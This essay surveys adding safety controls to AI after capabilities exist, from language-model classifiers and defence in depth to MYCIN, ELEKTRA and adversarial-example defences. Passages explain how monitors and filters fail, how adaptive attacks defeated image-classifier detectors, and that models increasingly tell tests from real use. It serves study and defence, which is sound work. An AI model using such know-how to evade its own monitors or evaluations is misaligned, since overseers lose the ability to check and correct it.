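# Adding safety controls to AI systems after their capabilities are built

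## What it means to add safety after the capability

A retrofitted control is a safeguard that someone adds to a system after the capability it limits exists. Developers have relied on such controls for most of the history of artificial intelligence. They have usually got a system to advise doctors, recognise photographs or write computer code first, then turned to the harm it could do. The alternative is built-in safety, which shapes the capability while developers are still creating it.

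A modern refrigerator has a safeguard built into its design. A magnetic latch holds the door shut, so a child who climbs inside can push it open. A smoke alarm is added to a finished house. The house burns as easily as before, and the alarm helps only if its battery is charged, smoke reaches the sensor and somebody wakes up. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare class the magnetic latch as a passive safeguard, which maintains safety by its mere presence. An active safeguard is less reliable because it works only when something detects the hazard and something corrects it. But passive safeguards restrict the designer, and sometimes nobody can find one that works. A safeguard added late can be passive, such as a fence around a finished machine, but most of those that developers add late to AI are active.

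### How developers make three kinds of AI system

Programmers build a rule-based expert system, the best-known commercial form of AI in the 1980s, by interviewing a specialist and turning the answers into rules of the form "if these facts hold, conclude this". A separate program, the inference engine, finds the rules whose conditions match the facts of a new case, adds their conclusions to those facts, and repeats this until it reaches an answer. The team then compares the system's answers with the specialist's and corrects the rules. Engineers usually add safeguards at this stage, when the rules already give sensible answers, either as more rules or as a separate check on the output. Because people can read every rule, an engineer can at least find where a new one has to go.

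An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign", and it learns to do this from examples rather than from rules that someone writes. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect labelled pictures and start with random weights. They feed in a picture, measure how far the output is from the correct label, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, they freeze the weights and measure accuracy on pictures held back from training. They usually look for defences against deliberately altered pictures only after they have an accurate classifier.

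A language model is also a neural network, but its developers train it in two main stages (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, *From Model Training to Model Raising*, 2025). In the long first stage, pretraining, they adjust the network's weights so that it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text. Predicting text well takes grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, so the weights come to hold most of the model's skills. The resulting base model continues any text it receives, including harmful text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, notes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that models at this stage "lack built-in safety protocols".

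Developers usually add safeguards in the second stage, post-training. They fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, including some refusals. People or other AI systems then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The base model learned whatever it knows about poisons or computer viruses before post-training began.

The division between building a capability and adding safety is less clear than it was. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Whether safety was added after the capability therefore has to be judged one capability at a time. A model learns to refuse to discuss nerve agents after it has learned the relevant chemistry, but it may learn limits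 on what it does during a long programming task in the same months of post-training as the skill itself.

### Where a control can sit

The earliest place for a safety control is the training data. Developers can remove documents about weapons before pretraining so that the model never learns from them. This is the only common control that counts as built-in safety for a language model. The Frontier Model Forum identifies two weaknesses in this approach: much of the dangerous material is also useful, since the same biology is used to research vaccines and to modify pathogens, and a model can sometimes piece together the missing ability from harmless information.

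Developers can also build controls into the model's weights, through refusal training or through unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Other controls are added around the model, such as a safety classifier that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them. A probe is a variant that needs less computation. It reads the numbers the model computes internally and looks for patterns that accompany harmful output. Developers can also restrict access by verifying who a customer is, keeping some abilities for approved users, or running the model in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot reach other systems. Finally, people can review conversations that a classifier has flagged, or approve an action before the software carries it out. The Forum considers human review harder to exploit than automated checks, at least for now, but slow and difficult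 to scale.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the defences more finely, into eight stages from data collection to the maintenance of a running product. The Forum reports that developers rely more on measures around a deployed model than on limiting what the model knows, because they can implement and assess those measures more reliably.

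Developers also combine several imperfect safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence in depth, an approach long used in nuclear power. Suppose a plant has three barriers and each fails once in a hundred emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million emergencies. If the same cause always defeats all three, they fail together once in a hundred. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, explains in her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) that nuclear engineers justified the first calculation by building barriers on different physical principles, and that replacing physical devices with software invalidates it. Language models may have the same problem. Refusal training and a safety classifier may both depend on neural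 networks that learned from similar examples of harmful text, in which case a wording that gets past one is more likely to get past the other.

### Why the capability usually comes first

Developers add safety after capability partly out of habit. According to Aydin and colleagues, early models could do so little that researchers mainly needed to make them stronger, and when the models became powerful, developers kept the same training procedure and added safety at the end. Commercial pressure also encourages this order. Aydin and colleagues propose putting values into pretraining instead, but they report no experiment testing the idea.

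Safety also comes after capability for technical reasons. Pretraining produces general abilities, and nobody can list in advance what people will do with them. A company that trains a model on a large part of the internet finds out what the model can do by testing it afterward. The safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes formalize this order. A developer first assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and applies the safeguards if it has. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

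Redoing earlier stages of development is also expensive. Removing a document from the training data after pretraining means repeating the longest stage, which is why researchers pursue unlearning even though it is unreliable. Older engineering projects faced similar costs. Leveson recounts that investigators of the American Atlas missile explosions around 1960 found so many serious deficiencies that the government retired the whole weapon rather than pay for the modifications.

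Many harms also appear only in use. In *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, an MIT Press interview published by MIT News, Leveson said that engineers now build systems too complex for anyone to determine all their behaviour beforehand. Testing before release has since become harder for AI in particular. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. This is the hardest reason for adding safety later to dispute, because even a developer with unlimited money and no competitors would discover some harms too late to design against them.

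### The older debate in security and safety engineering

Computer scientists were arguing about adding safeguards to finished systems half a century before ChatGPT. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and it asked a panel of specialists how to keep secret files from users who had no right to them. The panel concluded in Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, that if a system's designers had not planned for security from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Those designers had assumed a friendly commercial setting where any violations would be accidental. In the more detailed *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson judged that existing systems gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attack.

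The usual remedy was the tiger team, a group of skilled testers who tried to break in so that programmers could patch the holes they found. Anderson considered this weak evidence of security because the result depends on who is on the team. Patching the holes a team finds doesn't ensure that it found them all. If a team fails to break in, that shows only that the system's security is unknown, though no known team had failed. Developers of language models now call this practice red-teaming, and the same reasoning applies.

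Instead of patching, Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to reach data or programs against a list of what the user may do. It had to meet three conditions: nobody could tamper with it, nothing could bypass it, and it was small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The Honeywell operating system GCOS III fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check while its own code ran on a user's behalf, and that code came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A filter around a language model can meet the second condition if every request passes through it, but a filter that is itself a large neural network cannot meet the third. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4, for example, has 12 billion weights, and nobody can check a network of that size against every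 possible input.

Anderson did allow for late controls in one situation. Existing machines could serve people with different security clearances if those people could only query a database, not write programs, and if trustworthy staff had built the software. A retrofit is more likely to work when the system's use is narrow. A general-purpose language model accepts any request in any wording, so it is among the hardest systems to retrofit.

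Safety engineers came to a similar preference after accidents with the Atlas missiles. Four of the 71 missiles in the Atlas F fleet blew up in their silos within eighteen months of entering service. Each designer had been responsible for his own component, and the faults were in how the components worked together. Leveson describes one silo where the engineers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. They had not considered that after a drill the missile would have to be lowered with its fuel still on board, and it fell the last five feet.

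Leveson's central claim, which she draws from such cases, is that safety is a property of a whole system and never of one part. A valve can reliably open when it should, but in *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013) calls statements about the "safety of the valve" meaningless unless they take its surroundings into account. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make essentially the same point about AI when they say that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database. A single safety certification for a model therefore cannot cover every system it might be connected to.

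Leveson also holds that late protection usually costs more and works less well, since designers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety in the early phases of a project. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a 1980 handbook and measures decisions rather than accidents. The 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, cited in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), illustrates the danger better. A piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. An added safeguard can cause this kind of accident because it is one more component that can interact with the others.

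The case against retrofits is not conclusive, because repeated fixing has worked very well in commercial aviation, where investigators study each crash and manufacturers change the design. Leveson attributes this to aircraft designs changing slowly, so that old lessons still apply. The fatality rate also took fifty years to fall about a hundredfold, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). AI developers, by contrast, replace their models within months, and some of their users look for new weaknesses in the safety controls.

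The other objection comes from resilience engineers, who study how people keep complicated systems running. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) contrasts their view with Leveson's. In Leveson's view, an accident reveals a hazard that the design failed to control. Resilience engineers answer that every design is incomplete and that operators make up for the gaps by adapting their work. If they are right, some safety will always be added late, so it matters whether the design left room for it. Barak gives the example of software updates, where discovering a flaw helps only if engineers have already built a secure way to send out the repair.

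### Four questions to ask of any added control

Added safety controls differ in when they are added and where they operate. A developer may add a control between two stages of training, just before release, or after the public has been harmed, and each delay leaves fewer options. The control may be inside the system, in its rules or weights, or outside it, where it can only monitor and block.

The next question is who or what works against the control. Anderson's distinction between accident and attack matters here, because a control that handles random error may do nothing against a person who studies it. A bored or hurried user falls somewhere between accident and attack. The last question is how people measured the control's success. Blocked attacks, a red team that gave up, and a fall in injuries are very different kinds of evidence, and only injuries measure harm directly.

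## Rule-based expert systems: drug safety in MYCIN and signal checks in ELEKTRA

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed it during the 1970s, and many later expert systems copied its design. Its medical knowledge consisted of roughly 500 if-then rules, which the team wrote with specialists in infectious disease. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a standard laboratory dye turns it pink), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it belongs to the genus Bacteroides.

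MYCIN started from a question and worked backwards. To identify the organism causing an infection, its inference engine collected every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity. It treated each condition in those rules as a new question and looked for further rules that would answer it. If there were none, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so the engine gave each conclusion a certainty factor from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It multiplied the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions by the strength of the rule. If the rod shape was only 0.8 certain, the Bacteroides rule contributed 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A second rule of strength 0.5 for the same organism then added half of the remaining 0.52, giving 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The engine then looked for drugs that would work against the likely organisms, and MYCIN's drug-safety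 controls excluded any that were unsuitable for the patient, for example because of an allergy or the patient's age.

Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's advice in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). For each of ten difficult meningitis cases, they collected ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, the treatment the patient had received, and one each from five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a specialist in training, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged every prescription without knowing its source. They found MYCIN's acceptable in 65 percent of their ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable organism.

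MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so the study is stronger evidence that the program matched specialists than that it beat them. The result was still impressive for the time. But the judges rated prescriptions on paper, for one disease, and ten cases are too few to show how a program behaves in the rare situation where a normally sensible rule is wrong.

Ordinary practice did not reveal it either, because MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions at a terminal, and few hospitals then had a suitable computer. It was also unclear who would be responsible for bad advice. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, could still find no case law on this question in the United States, Europe or elsewhere.

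### The rule against tetracycline

William Clancey, a computer scientist who worked on MYCIN, examined one of its safety rules in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). The rule barred the program from prescribing tetracycline, a common antibiotic, to patients under eight years old. Tetracycline binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth, which permanently discolours the teeth. Because people don't want discoloured teeth, doctors avoid giving the drug to young children. MYCIN contained only the child's age and the prohibition, without the reasoning that connects them.

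Leaving out the reasoning behind the rule made no difference for most patients. A five-year-old with an ordinary infection can take another antibiotic, and the short rule excludes tetracycline as reliably as a longer one would. The team could therefore build a program that matched specialists without including the reasoning.

The omission matters when a child has an infection that could kill and a tetracycline is the best treatment. A doctor who knows that the harm is stained teeth will give the drug, but MYCIN could not weigh that harm against the risk of death because its rule did not mention teeth. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends doxycycline, a tetracycline, for children of any age with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease that can be fatal within days. Doxycycline also binds calcium less strongly than the older tetracyclines,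 so the expected harm is smaller.

The same gap prevents the program from extending the rule to related cases. Doctors usually avoid tetracycline in the later months of pregnancy too, because the teeth of the fetus are forming. Anyone who knows the reason for the age limit can work this out. A program that has only the limit needs a programmer to think of pregnancy and write a separate rule for it, as well as for every other exception and related case. The limit of eight is itself an approximation of the age by which most of the visible adult teeth have formed.

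The missing reasons became a practical problem when Clancey tried to teach with the finished rules. A doctor could ask MYCIN why it was requesting a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules involved. For tetracycline, it would display the age limit. In the late 1970s Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to train medical students. He found that students had trouble understanding and remembering the rules, although specialists had approved of the advice those rules produced.

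The trouble arose partly because the programmers had left some knowledge implicit in how they arranged the rules. One rule for meningitis applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition came first so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule distinguished this common sense from the medical evidence about which bacteria infect alcoholics, so a student reading it could easily mistake the age limit for a medical fact.

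However well GUIDON presented the rules, it could not recover reasons that the team had never entered. Clancey and Reed Letsinger therefore reorganised the medical knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN, which separated the diagnostic strategy from the facts about diseases. GUIDON is a clear case of a late addition failing because of what an earlier stage had left out, though it was a teaching tool and its failure put no patient at risk.

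*Safe expert systems* (1990), by John Fox, who worked on medical decision programs in Britain, discusses the same ability in human experts. It cites the psychologist James Shanteau's finding that good experts "know when to make exceptions to general rules" and also know which decisions to leave alone. The usual method of building an expert system captured the general rules much better than it captured this judgment. Fox held that, in any system that made serious decisions, investigators must be able to establish the reasons for an error afterwards and, where practical, a skilled supervisor must be able to overrule the program. This second protection works best for the doctors who least need the program's advice, because a supervisor can make up for a missing reason only by already knowing it.

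### Checking the rules for gaps and conflicts

A large set of rules can also contain plain mistakes. Motoi Suwa, A. Carlisle Scott and Shortliffe wrote a program to find them, which they described in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982). They developed the program for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on chemotherapy.

The checker makes a table of every combination of conditions and finds the rules that apply to each. Suppose the dose of a drug depends on whether the patient's white cell count and platelet count are each low, normal or high. The table then has nine combinations. If a combination has no rule, one may be missing. If two rules give different doses for the same combination, they conflict. The checker also reports duplicate rules and rules that a broader rule makes unnecessary. A specialist then decides which of the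 reported problems are real, since some combinations never occur in practice.

This check is useful, and it covers every combination in the table, unlike a tiger team's search for holes. But the table has columns only for conditions already in the rules. If no rule mentions kidney function, the checker cannot report that it is missing. The tetracycline rule would pass because it conflicts with nothing and gives an answer for every age.

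Fox distinguishes between a sound system, which reasons correctly from the knowledge it has, and a safe one, whose advice doesn't lead to avoidable harm. Fox and Thomson point out that a program built to high standards and working as intended can still give bad clinical advice, because the patient has an unusual combination of conditions or the hospital lacks a resource the program assumes. Automatic checks can find contradictions and gaps in medical knowledge, but nobody can prove that the knowledge is complete or correct, and part of it will be out of date within a few years.

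Fox and Thomson conclude that safety needs its own process alongside ordinary quality control. Developers would begin with a hazard and operability analysis, in which a team goes through a planned system asking what could go wrong at each point and what would follow. Each hazard the team finds would create a requirement, and testers would later have to show that the design meets it. The amount of work would depend on which of four risk levels a program falls into, with programs that could recommend a harmful drug in the highest and programs with no identifiable effect on patients in the lowest. They also suggest "guardian" functions, which would watch how people use a system and intervene if a decision looked inappropriate or if nobody had acted on a known hazard.

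Fox and Thomson admit that few people have the skills for the most rigorous methods, and that the expense of their proposal could discourage companies from making useful medical software at all. They also report no trial of their scheme. By their account, developers had still been more concerned with whether their systems were effective than with whether they were safe, three decades after work on MYCIN began. Many developers relied on disclaimers for legal protection, but Fox and Thomson were advised that these would protect them very little.

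### Writing the hazard into the rule

Fox's colleagues at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London tried another approach in a chemotherapy program called OaSiS. Chemotherapy is a hard test for safety rules because the dose that works against a tumour is often close to the dose that threatens the patient's life, and a single clinic may follow as many as 40 treatment plans of 30 to 50 pages each. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, 1994) describes a safety review that the team carried out before building the prototype. They read many written plans, talked to clinical and pharmacy staff, and looked for the general patterns of reasoning behind particular warnings.

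They expressed these patterns as generic rules with blanks for the actions and effects. One pattern tells doctors what to avoid. In slightly simplified form, a doctor should not take action A during treatment B if all of the following hold:

- B is a necessary part of the plan.
- B produces an effect that is potentially hazardous.
- A makes that effect worse or more likely.
- There is an alternative to A without the effect.

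The cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin can both damage the kidneys, so doctors should use a different antibiotic during and just after cisplatin treatment. A MYCIN-style rule would have linked the two drugs directly. The OaSiS version includes kidney damage in the rule, so it also covers any other antibiotic that the program's drug information lists as harmful to the kidneys, and the programmer does not have to think of each pair of drugs.

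The last condition also acts as an exception. If every available antibiotic harms the kidneys, the condition fails and the prohibition no longer applies. The tetracycline rule had no such exception. The pattern is still crude because an effect either counts as potentially hazardous or does not. Stained teeth and kidney failure would count equally, and a drug with a slightly worse alternative would be treated the same as a drug with an excellent one. Hammond and colleagues were experimenting with a richer logic that could express that one action is preferable to another, or that an action is safe, authorised or obligatory during a certain period.

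Other patterns covered protective treatment, such as giving fluids before chemotherapy that is likely to cause vomiting, and warnings about actions that are dangerous if done wrongly. In some of the examples, the purpose of an instruction is hard to tell from the instruction alone. Staff must shake one drug suspension well before giving it but must never shake another drug, GM-CSF. Someone who knew only the first instruction might reasonably apply it to the second drug.

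Hammond and colleagues used some of these patterns to check the doctor's decisions as well as the program's. If the doctor changed a treatment that OaSiS had proposed, the program tested the change against the hazard rules before accepting it. The researchers did not know how to represent some statements. One was that doctors should not treat a high level of bilirubin, a substance measured to check the liver, as a reason to reduce the dose of the drug etoposide. This statement rules out one reason for changing a treatment, and none of their patterns could express that.

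The paper on OaSiS was written when the system was about to enter a preliminary trial in a cancer clinic, so it contains no evidence that the hazard rules prevented harm. It does show that a team can record the reason for a prohibition in a form that a program can use, at least for common types of hazard. The review took place before the programming, when staff who understood the reasons were already going through the treatment plans with the team. Collecting the same reasons for a finished set of several hundred rules would have meant going back over every one.

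### A second channel for railway signals

ELEKTRA is an electronic interlocking, a system that prevents a railway station's signals from directing trains into a collision. It lets a train enter a route only if the points (movable rails that guide trains between tracks) are correctly positioned and locked, and no other train is on the route or about to cross it. Alcatel Austria, formerly ITT Austria, began developing ELEKTRA in 1985, and the first installation went into operation in 1989 (Kantz and Koza, 1995, *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*).

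ELEKTRA's engineers divided the work between two channels, an arrangement known as a safety bag. When a signaller requests a route, the logic channel works out which points have to move and which signal to clear, and it prepares the commands. The safety channel keeps its own record of the state of the station and checks each command against safety rules. The equipment acts only when both channels agree, so if the logic channel tries to clear a signal while points on the route are in the wrong position, the signal stays red.

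Two copies of the same program would approve the same dangerous command, so the engineers programmed the channels differently, a method called design diversity. The logic channel, which carries out requests, is a conventional program. Peter Klein, in *The Safety-Bag Expert System in the Electronic Railway Interlocking System Elektra* (1991), describes the safety channel as an expert system made of if-then rules. These rules resemble the railways' existing written regulations, so a signalling expert can compare the two without tracing the steps of a conventional program.

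Even a correct program can give the wrong result if a hardware component wears out. Kantz and Koza report that ELEKTRA guards against this by using computers in groups of three. If one gives a different result from the other two, the system can continue with those two and bring the faulty one back into service while trains keep running.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype with about 100 to 200 rules in its safety channel. ELEKTRA is fairly close to Anderson's reference monitor, since every command passes through the check and the rules are few enough for people to examine one by one. However, the inference engine that applies the rules is more complicated, and it also has to be correct.

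It also has to be fast. Nejdl and colleagues wrote their prototype in OPS83, an existing language for rule-based programs. Alcatel's engineers then developed their own, PAMELA, because they found that most available languages could not handle time-critical problems efficiently. Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988) explain in *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control* that a signal from the track can arrive while the engine is still working out which rules apply to an earlier event. If the engine accepts the signal immediately, it may mix old and new information about the station. PAMELA therefore completes each change to its stored facts before it begins another. It also lets programmers mark rules as urgent, so that they take effect as soon as their conditions hold, even in the middle of another rule. A team that decided on a rule-based check after finishing the rest of the interlocking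 would have had to fit all of this around a design that made no allowance for it.

Programming the two channels differently reduces shared mistakes but does not eliminate them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) by having 27 programmers or pairs of programmers write the same program separately, then running every version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict, apparently because different people find the same parts of a problem difficult. ELEKTRA's channels differ more than those programs did, since one works out what to do and the other only checks whether it is safe, which is easier. But both depend on the same railway regulations, so if the regulations omit a hazard, both channels will probably miss it.

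About 15 ELEKTRA systems were in operation by 1995. In January 2002 Alcatel delivered one with 188 sets of points to the marshalling yard at Wels and called it the largest electronic interlocking in Austria (Progressive Railroading, *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system*, 2002). A national railway's repeated purchases are better evidence than any of the medical programs can offer, but they do not show the accident rate or how many dangerous commands the safety channel stopped.

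### Why the railway check was easier to get right

The two cases only partly support the conclusion that ELEKTRA succeeded because its engineers planned the safety check from the start, and that MYCIN's safety rules fell short because its developers did not think about safety early enough. Planning early allowed Alcatel to give the safety channel its own computers, its own record of the station and eventually its own programming language. MYCIN's developers discarded the reasons for their rules while they were building the program, and nobody could recover them from the finished version.

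But ELEKTRA's rules, like MYCIN's rule against tetracycline, do not include their reasons, and a rule against clearing a signal while the points are wrong works anyway. One explanation is that a railway has a safe state, with its trains stopped. If the safety channel rejects a harmless command, a train waits and passengers are late. But a dangerously ill child may die if a doctor withholds an antibiotic. A rule without its reasons is therefore much less risky on a railway than in medicine.

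Exceptions are also rarer on a railway than in medicine, and easier to hand to people. When a signal fails, staff who understand what it was there to prevent follow a separate procedure to authorise a train to pass it, usually at low speed. A station has a fixed layout and a limited number of possible routes, and railways had been writing down their safety rules for more than a century before anyone programmed them. Infections vary from patient to patient, and medical knowledge keeps changing. Rules without their reasons therefore fail when someone has to make an exception or deal with a new case, but they can work very well where this rarely happens.

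These differences also make it impossible to tell how much of ELEKTRA's success came from planning the check early. A separate channel added to an existing interlocking might have worked nearly as well. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) suggest a similar approach for modern neural networks, adding AI to a working control system and keeping the old controller as a backup. A monitor watches the state of the equipment and returns control to the old controller if the AI takes the equipment outside set limits. The AI itself then does not have to be safe, and it can keep learning while in use.

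Winther and Fredriksen require that the monitor detect trouble before the equipment becomes unsafe, that the old controller be able to recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor interfere with the old controller. They have in mind industrial plants and vehicles, where engineers can measure a temperature or a distance and know which values are dangerous. Separate filters around language models use the layout of the safety bag, but nobody has a comparable list of limits for what a piece of text might help someone do.

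Neither MYCIN nor ELEKTRA faced users who were trying to defeat it. A doctor had no reason to lie to MYCIN about a child's age to obtain tetracycline, and could have prescribed the drug without it. A signaller using ELEKTRA wants trains to arrive safely. Both systems had to handle only accidents, in Anderson's sense, so their records don't show how well such rules would withstand deliberate attack.

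## Defences added to trained image classifiers

Unlike MYCIN and ELEKTRA, image classifiers have faced deliberate attacks since about 2013, when researchers showed that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel it. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Over the next seven years researchers proposed dozens of defences, many of them additions to classifiers that already worked well, and other researchers soon defeated most of these defences. Both sides published their methods and results, which left an unusually complete record of how added controls perform under attack.

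### How a tiny change produces a wrong label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each point. An attacker can use the same calculation that developers use in training, but to change these numbers instead of the classifier's weights. The calculation produces a gradient, which gives the direction to shift each number to make a wrong label more likely. After many small shifts, the picture usually looks the same to a person but gets a different label.

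If a classifier f gives a picture x its correct label y, an adversarial example is a picture x + δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y and the change δ is smaller than some limit. One measure of the size of δ is the largest change to any single number in x. Another is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The changes can be extremely small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) could make a classifier give a photograph any label they chose by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest possible step in brightness. They did this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers also use two easier test sets, CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

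Keeping a classifier's weights secret only partly protects it, because an adversarial example made for one classifier often works on another, even one trained with a different method on different images.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was one of the first defences to look convincing. Its developers trained a classifier and recorded its full output for every training picture, such as "80 percent seven, 20 percent one" for a handwritten seven. They then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce these outputs instead of the bare labels. During both rounds of training, they divided the network's final scores by a constant called the temperature, often 100, and they removed the constant when they put the second network into use. They hoped the softer labels would remove the blind spots that attackers exploited.

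Defensive distillation appeared very effective at first, reducing the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against a second, faster attack. The same month, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified standard attack succeeded on 96.4 percent of handwritten digits. In a longer paper a month later, they reported a 100 percent success rate on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

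The defence had worked by accident. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Once the developers removed this constant, called the temperature, the outputs were so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, and the attack programs had no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still existed, and when Carlini and Wagner trained classifiers at a range of temperatures, they found that higher temperatures stopped the old attack more often but had no effect on how far a picture was from its nearest adversarial example.

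### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered pictures instead of trying to label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and defeated all of them. They tested the detectors first against an attacker who did not know the detector existed, and then against one who knew everything about it.

One detection method retrained the classifier with an extra label, "adversarial". On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of the adversarial pictures made by an attacker who did not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only 10 percent larger than those needed without the detector. On CIFAR-10, this kind of detector was poor even against the uninformed attacker, because catching 70 percent of adversarial examples meant also rejecting 40 percent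 of ordinary pictures.

The strongest of the ten detectors ran the classifier about 30 times with random parts of it switched off, and rejected a picture if the answers varied too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95 percent of attacks designed without knowledge of the detector. It still caught 60 percent when Carlini and Wagner first designed an attack to evade it. They then realised they had chosen a poor mathematical goal for the attack, replaced it, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defence. On CIFAR-10, the detector did force the attacker to make changes five times as large as would otherwise have been needed, but people still could not see them.

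The least effective detectors were themselves neural networks. An attacker who can fool one network can usually search for a picture that fools two at once.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 researchers routinely tested their defences against strong attacks, and many defences seemed to pass. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all with evidence that they could withstand an attacker who knew the classifier's weights. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, the same effect that defensive distillation relied on. These defences prevent the attacker from calculating a useful direction in which to change the image, but they do not remove the adversarial examples.

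A defence can deny an attacker a useful gradient in three ways. It can include a step such as rounding, which has no usable gradient. It can change the picture at random, so that a gradient calculated for one change is wrong for the next. Or it can pass the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. Athalye and colleagues got round each of these, for example by averaging the gradient over many random changes. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table gives the share of pictures that four of the defended classifiers still labelled correctly under attack.

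| Defence | How it works | Test set | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Uses a second network to make the picture more typical | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing | Changes the picture's size and adds a border at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Alter the picture, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean pictures | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

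The developers of random resizing had considered a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. In the published results for another defence, thermometer encoding, one version kept 80 percent accuracy against an attacker who knew its weights, but only 67 percent against adversarial examples made for a different classifier. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so these results already showed that the first attack was weak.

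### Why the tests misled

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for a particular defence after it is complete, knowing how it works. Testing a defence without adaptive attacks shows only whether it stops attacks designed for something else. Almost any change to a classifier can disrupt those attacks, even if it would not stop an attack designed for the changed classifier.

Researchers accepted this criticism and began testing new defences against adaptive attacks, but passing these tests did not reliably show that a defence worked. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, although almost all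 had passed such a test, and found that most gave no protection at all.

The defenders' usual mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so they concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated. In all but one case, the defence's developers agreed that the attack worked. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to cover a variety of ideas, not at random, and they did not rule out that some of the ideas could help in another form.

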